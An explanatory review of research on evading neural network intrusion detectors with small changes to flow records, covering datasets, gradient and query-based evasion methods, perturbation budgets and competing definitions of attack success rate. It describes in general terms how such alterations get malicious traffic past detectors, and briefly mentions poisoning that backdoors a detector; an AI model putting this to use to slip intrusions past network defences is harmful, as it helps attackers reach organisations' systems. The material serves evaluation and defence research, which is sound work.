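# Evasion of neural network intrusion detectors by small input changes, and what attack success rates measure

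## Flow records, neural detectors and missed intrusions

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when it finds signs of malicious activity, such as password guessing or flooding a server with requests to knock it offline. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Signatures produce few false alarms, but they become outdated and miss new attacks, as Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). Researchers have therefore turned to detectors that learn from examples of traffic. Many of these are neural networks, which take a list of numbers summarising a connection and return a score for how malicious it looks.

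A small, well-chosen change to the numbers that describe a malicious connection can make a neural detector classify it as benign. Researchers report how often this works as an attack success rate. The meaning of that rate depends on how traffic is converted into numbers and how often the detector misses unaltered intrusions.

### From packets to an alert

In an invented example, a machine outside an organisation opens a remote-login session on one of its servers and tries a few passwords. The data travels as packets, small chunks that each carry the addresses of sender and receiver, and they arrive interleaved with the packets of thousands of other conversations. A program called a flow exporter groups packets that share five values: the two network addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs communicating at each end) and the transport protocol.

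The exporter also needs a rule for when a group ends. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the source code of CICFlowMeter, the exporter used to create two of the most-used research datasets. In CICFlowMeter, a packet that belongs to no open group starts a new one, and the group closes when the connection ends or after 120 seconds. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one such connection or time window.

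When the flow closes, the exporter writes a flow record, which is a single row of numbers called features. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* lists more than 80 features for CICFlowMeter, and most fall into a few groups.

| Feature group | What it records | Value in the password example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Time the flow lasted | 2.4 seconds |
| Counts | Packets sent, packets carrying particular control flags | 22 packets |
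| Sizes | Total bytes; smallest, largest and mean packet | 150 bytes per outgoing packet, on average |
| Timing | Gaps between packets, spells of activity and idleness | 0.11 seconds between packets, on average |
| Direction | The same statistics for each side separately | 12 packets forward, 10 back |

"Forward" means the direction of the flow's first packet. The row omits the data the two machines sent each other, including the passwords.

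The raw values are awkward for a neural network, because a duration in microseconds can run into the millions while a packet count may be 12. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) uses a common method, which takes the logarithm of one plus the value, subtracts that feature's average in the training data and divides by its standard deviation. For the 12 forward packets, the logarithm is about 2.56. If the training average were 1.6 and the standard deviation 0.8, the network would receive 1.2, meaning somewhat more packets than usual. Researchers usually state the size of a permitted change in these rescaled units.

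The row then passes through several layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces a score, here between 0 and 1. During training, the network processes many records labelled benign or malicious, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Zaro used a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along the list of features, and a transformer, which treats each feature as a token and computes how much each should influence the others.

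A record raises an alert if its score is above a chosen threshold. Zaro ran each detector on benign records kept out of training and set its threshold at the score that 99% of them fell below. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the password-guessing flow scores 0.93. Whoever manages the network gets an alert. If the same activity had produced a record scoring 0.49, there would have been no alert.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

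A detector can be right or wrong about a malicious flow and right or wrong about a benign one, which gives four outcomes. With invented numbers, for 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign flows:

| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious flows | 950 detected (true positives) | 50 missed (false negatives) |
| Benign flows | 100 false alarms (false positives) | 9,900 passed (true negatives) |

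The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious flows that raise an alert, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The miss rate is the share of malicious flows that raise no alert, so it equals one minus the detection rate, here 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise an alert, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

Accuracy, the share of all flows classified correctly, can be misleading. It is 98.6% in this table, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 90.9%, because most of the flows are benign. The imbalance is far greater in real traffic, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more alerts than an analyst can review.

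Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The same invented detector might behave like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 10% |

Unless the scores of benign and malicious flows separate completely, no threshold eliminates both false positives and missed attacks. In many applications, a designer can decide which error matters less and accept more of it. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) argue in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that intrusion detection does not allow this, because a single miss can mean a successful break-in. A detection rate is therefore of little use without its false-positive rate.

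The threshold also affects how hard the detector is to evade. The password-guessing flow scored 0.93. With the threshold at 0.9, lowering the score by a little over 0.03 suppresses the alert, while at 0.5 the score has to fall by a little over 0.43. Two studies could apply identical alterations to identical networks and report different success rates just because one used a lower threshold and tolerated more false alarms.

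### What counts as evasion

Evasion means altering malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as benign, without changing the detector. The altered input must still carry out the intrusion, such as password guessing, and the alteration must be the reason the detector no longer raises an alert. Papers use "attack" for both the intrusion and the evasion, often in the same paragraph, so it helps to keep them apart.

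A detector can miss an intrusion that nobody has altered. After Engelen and colleagues corrected the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, it held only 12 flows of SQL injection, in which an intruder slips database commands into a web form. Three of these were in the test set, and the classifier called all three benign, although nobody had disguised them. They were rare, and perhaps hard to tell from normal web traffic. Counting these misses as evasions would attribute the detector's own errors to an attacker.

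A detector can also miss an unseen attack family, a type of intrusion absent from its training data. Again no one has tampered with the input, but these flows may look like nothing the detector trained on, whereas an altered flow usually stays close to the known intrusion it started from. Zaro measured the two kinds of miss separately, and detectors that withstood small alterations still missed many flows from families held out of training. "Zero-day" usually means a previously unknown attack, but some authors use it for new disguises of old ones.

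Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker plants malicious samples in the training data, so the detector is already compromised when it goes into service. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) describes a case in which poisoned data implanted a backdoor in a detector for internet-connected devices, leading it to classify malicious traffic as benign. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. The paper treats model stealing separately. In that attack, the attacker queries a detector to build a close copy, which isn't evasion but can be useful for testing evasion attacks.

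In network security, an older meaning of "evasion" refers to attacks that exploit packet reassembly rather than a trained model. A signature-based detector that searches the contents of traffic must first reassemble the packets into the message that the receiving computer will read. Computers do not all reassemble damaged or overlapping pieces in the same way, so an attacker can send packets that the detector reassembles into something harmless while the target receives the attack. Better reassembly fixes this problem, but it would not help a neural network that misjudges a correctly computed flow record.

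### The datasets behind the numbers

Testing a detector requires traffic with each flow labelled. Real traffic is confidential, and even experts struggle to tell which parts of it are malicious, so most public datasets come from testbeds where researchers stage both ordinary use and intrusions. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 89 public datasets, but evasion research uses far fewer. The same datasets recur in the studies that Alatwi and Morisset (2021) reviewed in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*.

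The oldest dataset in regular use is NSL-KDD. Its traffic comes from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which synthesised weeks of activity meant to resemble that of Air Force bases. The 1999 dataset KDD'99 represents this traffic as about five million connection records with 41 features each. Ten years later, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that 78% of its training records and 75% of its test records were duplicates. They also trained seven standard algorithms three times each, and all 21 resulting classifiers agreed on the correct label for 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records, so almost any method would have looked good. The researchers created NSL-KDD to fix these problems by dropping the duplicates and favouring the harder records, which left 125,973 for training and 22,544 for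 testing. They warned that it might still not represent real networks. Some of its features, such as the number of failed logins, come from the contents of packets, so its rows are not quite flow records in the modern sense.

The UNSW-NB15 dataset dates from 2015. A commercial traffic generator, IXIA PerfectStorm, produced both the normal activity and the nine types of attack. UNSW, the Australian university that published the dataset, reports 100 GB of captured packets and 2.54 million records. Fraunhofer FKIE's catalogue entry *UNSW-NB15* lists a total run of 31 hours on fewer than 45 machines.

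The other two datasets come from the University of New Brunswick in Canada. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* describes network traffic captured over five working days in July 2017. Software imitated the habits of 25 users. Monday had no intrusions, and from Tuesday to Friday the researchers ran scheduled attacks, including password guessing, denial of service, web attacks, a botnet and port scans. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the idea at a larger scale on Amazon's cloud, with 50 machines attacking a simulated company of 420 computers and 30 servers. CICFlowMeter turned both captures into flow records, which the researchers labelled largely by address and time, so a flow between the attacker's machine and the victim's during a scheduled attack counted as malicious.

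### What went wrong in CIC-IDS2017

Engelen and colleagues re-examined the raw packets of CIC-IDS2017, which researchers had largely trusted for several years, and found problems at nearly every stage of the dataset's creation.

In TCP, the protocol that carries most web and login traffic, each side normally sends a FIN packet when it has nothing more to send, and the connection is over once both have done so. CICFlowMeter, the tool that divided the traffic into flows, ended each flow at the first FIN. The few remaining packets then formed a separate flow with the same label as the original. These leftover flows, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of the dataset. Some were labelled as attacks even though they recorded only the end of a connection.

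Labelling by timetable caused a different problem. Many flows between attacker and victim were labelled as attacks even though the attacker had sent no data, because the connection had failed or stayed empty. Once the team set these aside as "attempted", the number of flows labelled as web password guessing fell from 1,507 to 151, and the number labelled as cross-site scripting (planting hostile code in a web page) fell from 652 to 27. Some of those drops come from rejoining the appendices, but most come from the empty connections.

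The feature values had errors too. In 2022 Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, counted 34 miscalculated features in the published files. The version of CICFlowMeter they tested still had several bugs in which it divided whole numbers and dropped the fraction. In the password-guessing example, such a bug would record the ratio of 10 packets back to 12 forward as 0 instead of 0.83. They also found port scans that seem to be labeled benign. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports packets captured twice or out of order, and attacks with no label. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, documented further errors in both Canadian datasets and released a rebuilt version.

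Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the original data and again after the corrections. Its accuracy was 0.99 both times, but its detection rate for botnet flows rose from 45% to 99%. On the original data, the forest had learned to detect packets that reset a connection, so it was recognising failed connections instead of botnet activity. This did not show in the overall accuracy because benign flows dominated the average.

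Some flaws made the detectors look better than they were, and others made them look worse. A bigger problem for evasion studies is that a classifier relying on an accidental pattern in the data may be easy or hard to fool for reasons unrelated to intrusions.

### Why near-perfect scores are ceilings

Clean data does not solve the problem, because detectors also get nearly perfect scores on it. Zaro used the version rebuilt by Liu and colleagues, removed a further 384,774 flows (almost all exact duplicates) and set every threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. Detection rates on known types of attack were still between 99.9% and 100%. Zaro calls these numbers "a ceiling, not an estimate of field performance".

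One reason is that researchers usually shuffle all the flows and split them at random into training and test sets. But a password-guessing tool makes thousands of nearly identical connections in an hour, so the test set contains many near-copies of flows the detector trained on, even after exact duplicates are removed. Zaro reran the experiment with the earliest 70% of each type of traffic for training and the latest 30% for testing. The tree-based detectors' results barely changed, and they still caught at least 99.5% of malicious flows. The convolutional network's detection rate fell from 99.95% to 96.2%, so it went from missing about one malicious flow in 2,000 to missing about one in 26. False alarms also rose, to between 1.4% and 1.6%, because a threshold set on earlier benign traffic no longer fitted the later traffic.

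This is still an easy test, because the later flows come from the same week, the same staged network and the same attack tools. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that every real network has its own users and layout, that traffic changes as people connect new devices, and that testbeds tend to oversimplify these conditions. The exporter can also differ. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), neither CICFlowMeter nor its patched version has a standard active timeout, the rule ordinary network equipment uses to split a long-running connection into successive records. The same long connection could therefore produce different records in the benchmark and on an operator's own equipment.

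A near-perfect benchmark score doesn't show how much worse a detector would do on a given network. Practitioners seem wary, since Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of real monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. Near-perfect scores are useful in evasion experiments, though. If a detector misses almost nothing in unaltered test traffic, nearly every miss after an alteration is due to the alteration. On a live network, the same detector would already miss some intrusions, so it would be much harder to tell which misses the alteration caused.

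## How small changes to a flow record alter the detector's decision

A detector that catches almost every intrusion in unaltered test traffic can still miss one after a change that looks negligible in each feature. The reason is easiest to see in a detector much simpler than a neural network.

### How small changes add up

In an invented example, a detector multiplies each of forty rescaled features by a weight of 0.1, adds the results to a constant and raises an alert when the total is above 0.5. A malicious flow scores 0.65. Lowering one feature by 0.05 reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, to 0.645, and the detector still raises an alert. Lowering all forty features by the same small amount reduces the score by 0.2, to 0.45, and the detector raises no alert.

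Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a record has n features, the weights have average size m and no feature may change by more than ε, the score can move by as much as ε × m × n. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of features, even though the limit on each feature stays at ε.

Real weights differ in size and sign, so an attacker has to lower features with positive weights and raise those with negative weights. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the forty features moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.03, far short of the 0.15 needed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adding random noise to training images also did little to harden networks against deliberate changes. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of deliberately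 altered images, and two trained with noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

They also tested a purely linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a coordinated change of 0.25 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

Small changes add up less across a flow record than across an image, because a flow record has fewer inputs. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and a flow record holds about 80. With the same average weight, a change of 0.05 to each input would move the image's score by about 15 and the forty-feature record's score by 0.2. This ratio is only a rough guide, because weights tend to change in size as the number of inputs grows, but it suggests that evading a flow detector will often require larger changes per feature or a detector that relies heavily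 on a few features.

### What differs in a neural network

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, because a feature's influence depends on the values of the others. The gradient takes the place of these weights, with one number per feature that gives how quickly the output changes as that feature rises from its current value. Training already uses gradients to adjust the network's internal weights, and the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input.

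Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the possible inputs into regions and compute a linear function within each one. The arithmetic of the forty-feature example holds exactly within a region, but the weights differ between regions, so the score can be nearly flat in one and very steep in another.

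Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, showed that a small input change can sharply alter a network's output. They trained a tiny network, with a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, on the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input fixed at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input was close to 0, small changes had little effect. A malicious flow can therefore be easy or hard to disguise, depending on where its record lies in the detector's input space.

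Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave too linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* by following the straight line from an image to its altered copy and recording every linear piece of the network it crossed. If the assumption held, both images would be on the same piece. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.

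Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had found that the raw class score, before the final step that turns it into a probability, followed nearly a straight line from an image to its altered version, with a correlation above 0.9. This looks like the opposite result, but the two teams used different alteration methods, and the findings can both be right because a slope can change abruptly from piece to piece while the overall trend stays straight. The gradient at the starting point is a useful guide for altering a record, but it becomes unreliable along the way.

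A detector that gives a flow a probability of 0.9999 may also seem unaffected by small changes to the flow even while its raw score falls steadily. This happens because the final step squeezes large raw scores towards 0 or 1, where further changes barely affect the probability. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the gradient of the final probability was roughly half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest altered one.

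It is still an open question why training produces such networks (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026). One influential account is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary data but not after small changes to the input. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that at least part of the cause is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

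Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The images that a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of one class vary in only about 20. The network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that any picture lies close to it. They tested only image models, and detectors that take a flow record of 80 numbers as input may behave differently.

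### Measuring the size of a change

Most studies describe an evasion with two conditions. For a malicious record x and a change δ, the score of x + δ must be below the threshold, and the size of δ must be at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner define the three usual ways to measure size:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one feature.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
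- L0 is the number of features that changed at all, regardless of how much.

The choice matters a good deal. These are three changes to the invented forty-feature record:

| Change | Fall in score | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 in one feature | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 in all forty | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 2.0 in one feature | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

The last two changes have the same effect on the detector. The change in the second row is forty times smaller than the one in the third by L∞, but forty times larger by L0. A change that a paper reports as "small" under one measure may be large under another.

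### Methods that use the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every feature once by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original record, x′ the altered one, θ the network's weights and y the true label. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the features. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative. For a malicious record, the loss rises as the score falls. In the forty-feature example every weight is positive, so FGSM subtracts ε from every feature. For a linear model, no other change within the same L∞ budget lowers the score more.

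In a network with many linear pieces, one big step can overshoot or follow a slope that soon turns. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present it as the many-step version of FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The record after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection that moves the record back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, three steps in the same direction would change a feature by 0.06, and the projection would reduce that change to 0.05.

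The path PGD takes depends on where it starts, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, so they conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. This conjecture is a large part of why PGD became a standard test. But PGD is a search, and its failure to find an evasion does not prove that none exists.

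### Methods that keep the change small or sparse

FGSM and PGD raise the detector's loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that moves the input into a chosen class. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the input crosses into that class. The method tries different weights for the penalty to find the smallest one that still produces a crossing. Another setting pushes the input well past the boundary, which helps when the altered input has to fool a different model. The method's natural result is the distance each record had to move.

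DeepFool, another minimum-change method, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary, recalculates and repeats until the class changes.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, limits how many features change. It calculates how strongly each feature affects each output, changes the two features that together most favour the target class, and repeats. It stops when the class changes or the limit on altered features is reached. On handwritten digits it succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the 784 pixels (roughly 32). The same percentage of an 80-feature flow record would be about three features.

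### What the attacker knows

All of these methods need gradients, so they need the network's weights. Researchers call this the white-box setting, and they use it to look for the worst case because it gives the attacker the most information.

In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes, which can take a great many queries. HopSkipJump uses only the final decision, not the score. Zaro used a simpler search, similar to SimBA. It goes through the alterable features in random order, tries moving each up or down by ε, and keeps any move that lowers the score. With 42 alterable features and two passes, this takes at most 168 trial scores per flow.

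At moderate budgets, Zaro's query search lowered the neural detectors' detection rates more than white-box PGD did, so an attack that uses less knowledge of the detector is not always weaker.

In the transfer setting, the attacker trains a substitute model, alters records until they fool it, and then tries them on the real detector. This often works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues argue, models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so the same directions of change mislead them. Transfer also lets the attacker use gradient methods against decision trees, which have no useful gradient. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) generates all its altered records with a single feed-forward network and then tests them on a range of other detectors.

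These labels cover attackers who are assumed to have different information. Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers from one who knows both the training data and the network down to one who only collects examples of inputs and outputs. A transfer attacker could be almost anywhere between these two. In a 2018 study by Yang and colleagues, described by Alatwi and Morisset, the substitute was trained on the same data as the target. An outsider would not normally have an organisation's labelled traffic, so the result shows what can happen when the substitute is about as good as possible.

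### From images to network data, 2017 to 2020

The idea of fooling a classifier with small input changes is older than modern neural networks. *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings* (Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2022) traces it to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that small edits to a message could fool a linear filter. Similar attacks on image classifiers followed about ten years later, and experiments on network intrusion detectors mostly used the image methods unchanged.

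According to Alatwi and Morisset, Rigaki tested FGSM and JSMA on network data in 2017 by using a substitute network to alter records, then passing them to other classifiers. JSMA reduced accuracy from 73% to as low as 45%. Rigaki judged FGSM unsuitable for traffic because it altered every feature, whereas JSMA altered about 6% of them.

The following year Wang compared four methods on NSL-KDD using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious record scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.44 under FGSM, below the 0.5 that random scoring would give. It fell only to 0.80 under Carlini and Wagner's method, perhaps because that method minimizes the change and so leaves records just past the decision boundary.

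Yang and colleagues tested black-box methods in the same year and found that ZOO was the most effective and the substitute model the least effective. By 2019, Clements and colleagues had reported 100% success against Kitsune, a lightweight detector for internet-connected devices, while changing as few as 1.38 features per record on average.

Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020), in *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier*, illustrate how these early tests worked, though their example is historical and has little bearing on current detectors. Their data came from a 2019 competition on recognising suspicious network events. Each row described a security alert rather than a single flow, using 26 features rescaled to between −1 and 1. They trained the classifier alongside a second network that generated fake attack records, hoping to make the classifier harder to fool.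 The trained classifier detected about 92% of attacks.

The team took 1,000 attack records and applied 500 FGSM steps of 0.00005 to each. The attack success rate was 96%. They then repeated the test without altering the features that had most influence on the result:

| Features left alone | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96% |
| The most influential | 72% |
| The two most influential | 60% |
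| The three most influential | 41% |

The paper gives the largest possible change to a feature as 0.0025, but 500 steps of 0.00005 add up to 0.025, ten times as much. Even the larger figure is only 1.25% of the range.

In the forty-feature example, freezing three features would reduce the fall in score from 0.2 to 0.185. Here, freezing three of 26 cut the success rate by more than half. This classifier probably depended on a few features far more than on the rest, which fits how few features were altered in the Rigaki and Clements experiments. The steps changed each feature without regard to the others, so real events might not be able to produce the altered rows.

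### What "small" means for a flow record

For images, people can judge whether a change is small by looking. A common limit for small colour images is 8/255 per colour value, about 3% of the range, and people often cannot see a change of that size. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of the distance measures matches human perception perfectly. Flow records have no comparable human judgement to match, since people don't judge by eye whether a record still resembles password guessing. A change to a flow record matters if it stops the intrusion from working or requires much more time or traffic from the intruder, and ε measures neither of these effects.

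Undoing Zaro's logarithmic rescaling converts ε back into packets and seconds. A step of ε multiplies one plus the original value by exp(ε × σ), where σ is the feature's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. Timing features can range from microseconds to minutes, so their σ is large and the same ε produces a bigger change.

Zaro calculated the factor for each of the 42 features that the evasion methods could change. The table shows the median and the password-guessing flow from the previous section. The duration column assumes that duration is a typical feature, and the packet column uses the invented standard deviation of 0.8.

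| ε | Median factor | A duration of 2.4 seconds becomes | 12 forward packets become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 2.8 seconds | 12 or 13 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 seconds | 14 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 12 seconds | 18 |

A budget of 0.2, a fifth of a standard deviation, nearly doubles a typical feature. At 0.5, a typical feature grows fivefold, and a quarter of the features grow by a factor of 13 or more. Steps in the other direction shrink values by the same factors, so the 2.4-second flow could also drop to about half a second.

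Zaro considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible for an intruder who controls the pace and size of outgoing packets, and treats 0.5 as a stress test. The neural detectors performed fairly well up to 0.2 and much worse at 0.5, so most of the evasion in that study required changes that few people would consider small.

Some values in a flow record, such as the packet count, must be whole numbers, so Zaro rounds them after each alteration. A small budget may therefore leave a count unchanged or move it by a whole packet.

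ε means something different under other rescaling methods, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which method a study used. If a study rescales duration linearly from 0–120 seconds to a scale of −1 to 1, a change of 0.025 (the true maximum in the experiment by Piplai and colleagues) equals 1.5 seconds. That is hardly noticeable in a flow of 100 seconds, but it is more than half the length of the password-guessing flow. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, the same ε changes long and short flows by roughly the same proportion.

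A small increase in perturbation size can greatly change how many flows are misclassified. Mohammadian and colleagues applied FGSM to a network trained on CIC-IDS2017, using 76 features. Of the 2,936 SSH password-guessing flows that the network had classified correctly, 4 changed class at ε = 0.001 and all changed at ε = 0.01. Such flows are nearly identical, so they may have crossed the decision boundary at about the same ε.

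The result also depended on which features could change. When every feature could change and ε was 0.01, 38.22% of all flows, including benign ones, changed class. The figure was 0.46% when only the 14 features based on packet headers could change.

Random changes of the same size help check whether a budget is small. In Zaro's tests, they reduced the detectors' performance by a few percentage points at most, as expected from the forty-feature example. Alatwi and Morisset describe a study by Alhajjar and colleagues in which random changes evaded a range of classifiers 96% of the time on NSL-KDD and more than 99% of the time on UNSW-NB15, about as often as three optimised methods. Random changes that succeed this often are probably large enough to move records out of the region the classifiers had learned to label malicious, whatever the direction, so the evasion probably doesn't depend on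 many small coordinated changes.

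## How attack success is defined and counted

The perturbation budget limits how much a record may be changed, and the attack success rate is the fraction of attempts in which a change within that limit gets a malicious flow past the detector. Both the numerator and the denominator vary between studies, because researchers disagree about whether to include flows that the detector had missed before they were altered and about which detector errors count as success.

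### Three counts of one experiment

Suppose a detector catches D of N malicious flows. After a researcher alters all N flows, the detector misses E of the D flows it had caught and still misses M of the others.

Alatawi divides all the altered flows that the detector classifies as normal by all altered flows:

ASR = (E + M) / N

The original misses, M, count as successes here, because the formula ignores how the detector classified each flow before the alteration.

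Espindola, Santin and colleagues, in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, leave the original misses out of both halves:

ASR = E / D

The detector is a small neural network trained on UNSW-NB15. At an alert threshold of 0.30, it detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service records. The attack success rate is calculated from only those 4,788.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, object to a common test of success, which asks only whether the detector's answer for the altered flow is wrong. That test mixes errors caused by the alteration with errors the model would have made anyway. They count a success only when the detector was right about the original flow and then changed its answer, but they keep every attempt in the denominator:

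ASR = E / N

In one of their tests, 2,706 of 4,533 attempts met this condition, a rate of 59.7%.

In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious flows. After an attacker alters the flows, the detector misses 540 of those 900 and still misses the other 100.

| | Detected after | Missed after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected before | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Missed before | 0 | 100 | 100 |

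| Definition | Calculation | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alatawi | (540 + 100) / 1,000 | 64% |
| Espindola and colleagues | 540 / 900 | 60% |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |

An alteration that did nothing would score 10% on Alatawi's definition, because the detector already missed 100 flows. An alteration that made the detector miss every flow it had originally caught would score only 90% on elShehaby and Matrawy's definition. E / D can range from 0 to 100%, however many flows the detector missed at the start.

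If the attacks the detector originally missed stay missed, (E + M) / N exceeds E / N by the original miss rate, which is 10 percentage points in the example and 3 for the detector that Espindola and colleagues tested. The two rates are nearly equal for the near-perfect benchmark detectors described earlier.

It matters a lot in Alatawi's experiment whether attack records that a detector already missed count as successes. The fifteen detectors tested caught between 43% and 98% of unaltered attack records. The worst was linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary between classes. It missed 57% of the unaltered records, so if those count as successes, an evasion method that changed nothing would have a success rate of about 57% against it.

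Alatawi doesn't list the detection rate on altered records alone, but it can be estimated from the published figures. The detection rate reported "after attack" combines 230,879 unaltered and 205,224 altered attack records. The estimates in the table below exclude the unaltered records and assume that the altered records were typical of the test set and that no record missed before alteration was detected afterward.

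| | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural network (multilayer perceptron) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed before alteration | 57% | 9% |
| Missed after alteration, (E + M) / N | 72% | 32% |
| Newly missed, of those detected before, E / D | 35% | 26% |
| Newly missed, of all altered, E / N | 15% | 23% |

For the same detectors and altered records, the linear method looks more than twice as easy to evade as the neural network under Alatawi's definition, but the neural network is easier to evade under elShehaby and Matrawy's.

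The paper gives the average success rate against undefended detectors as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results. The same calculation, applied to the average detection rates, gives about 0.56.

### From detection rates to a success rate

Some studies report no success rate. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) mainly gives each detector's detection rate under attack. The attacker alters only malicious traffic, so the detector's false alarms stay the same.

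In the invented example the detection rate falls from 90% to 36%, since 360 of the 1,000 flows still raise an alert. The 60% success rate follows from these two numbers:

1 − 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.60

The detector kept 36/90, or 40%, of its original detections, and therefore lost 60% of them.

The relation fails when some original misses turn into detections, which can happen when the alteration was prepared on a substitute model. If R flows change this way, the detector catches D − E + R flows after the alteration, and the calculation gives (E − R) / D instead of E / D. If 30 of the 100 original misses became detections, the detection rate after alteration would be 39% and the formula would give 56.7%, but the share of originally detected flows that escaped would still be 60%.

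The two detection rates must also come from the same flows, threshold and detector. Alatawi's average detection rate starts at 87% and falls to about 45% on the altered records, which gives a success rate of 49%. Including the unaltered records, which make up more than half of the total, raises the 45% to 67% and lowers the apparent success rate to 23%.

### Added traffic and falling scores

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, changed the traffic itself instead of the finished records, and in doing so they sometimes added packets of their own. This raises a question that doesn't come up when a researcher edits one row of numbers, namely whether the extra traffic sets off alerts. They use two measures to separate the effects. P is the number of alerts on the original malicious traffic,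 and P′ is the number afterwards:

- The malicious traffic evasion rate is 1 − P′(original) / P, where P′(original) leaves out alerts on the added traffic.
- The detection evasion rate is 1 − P′(all) / P, where P′(all) includes them.

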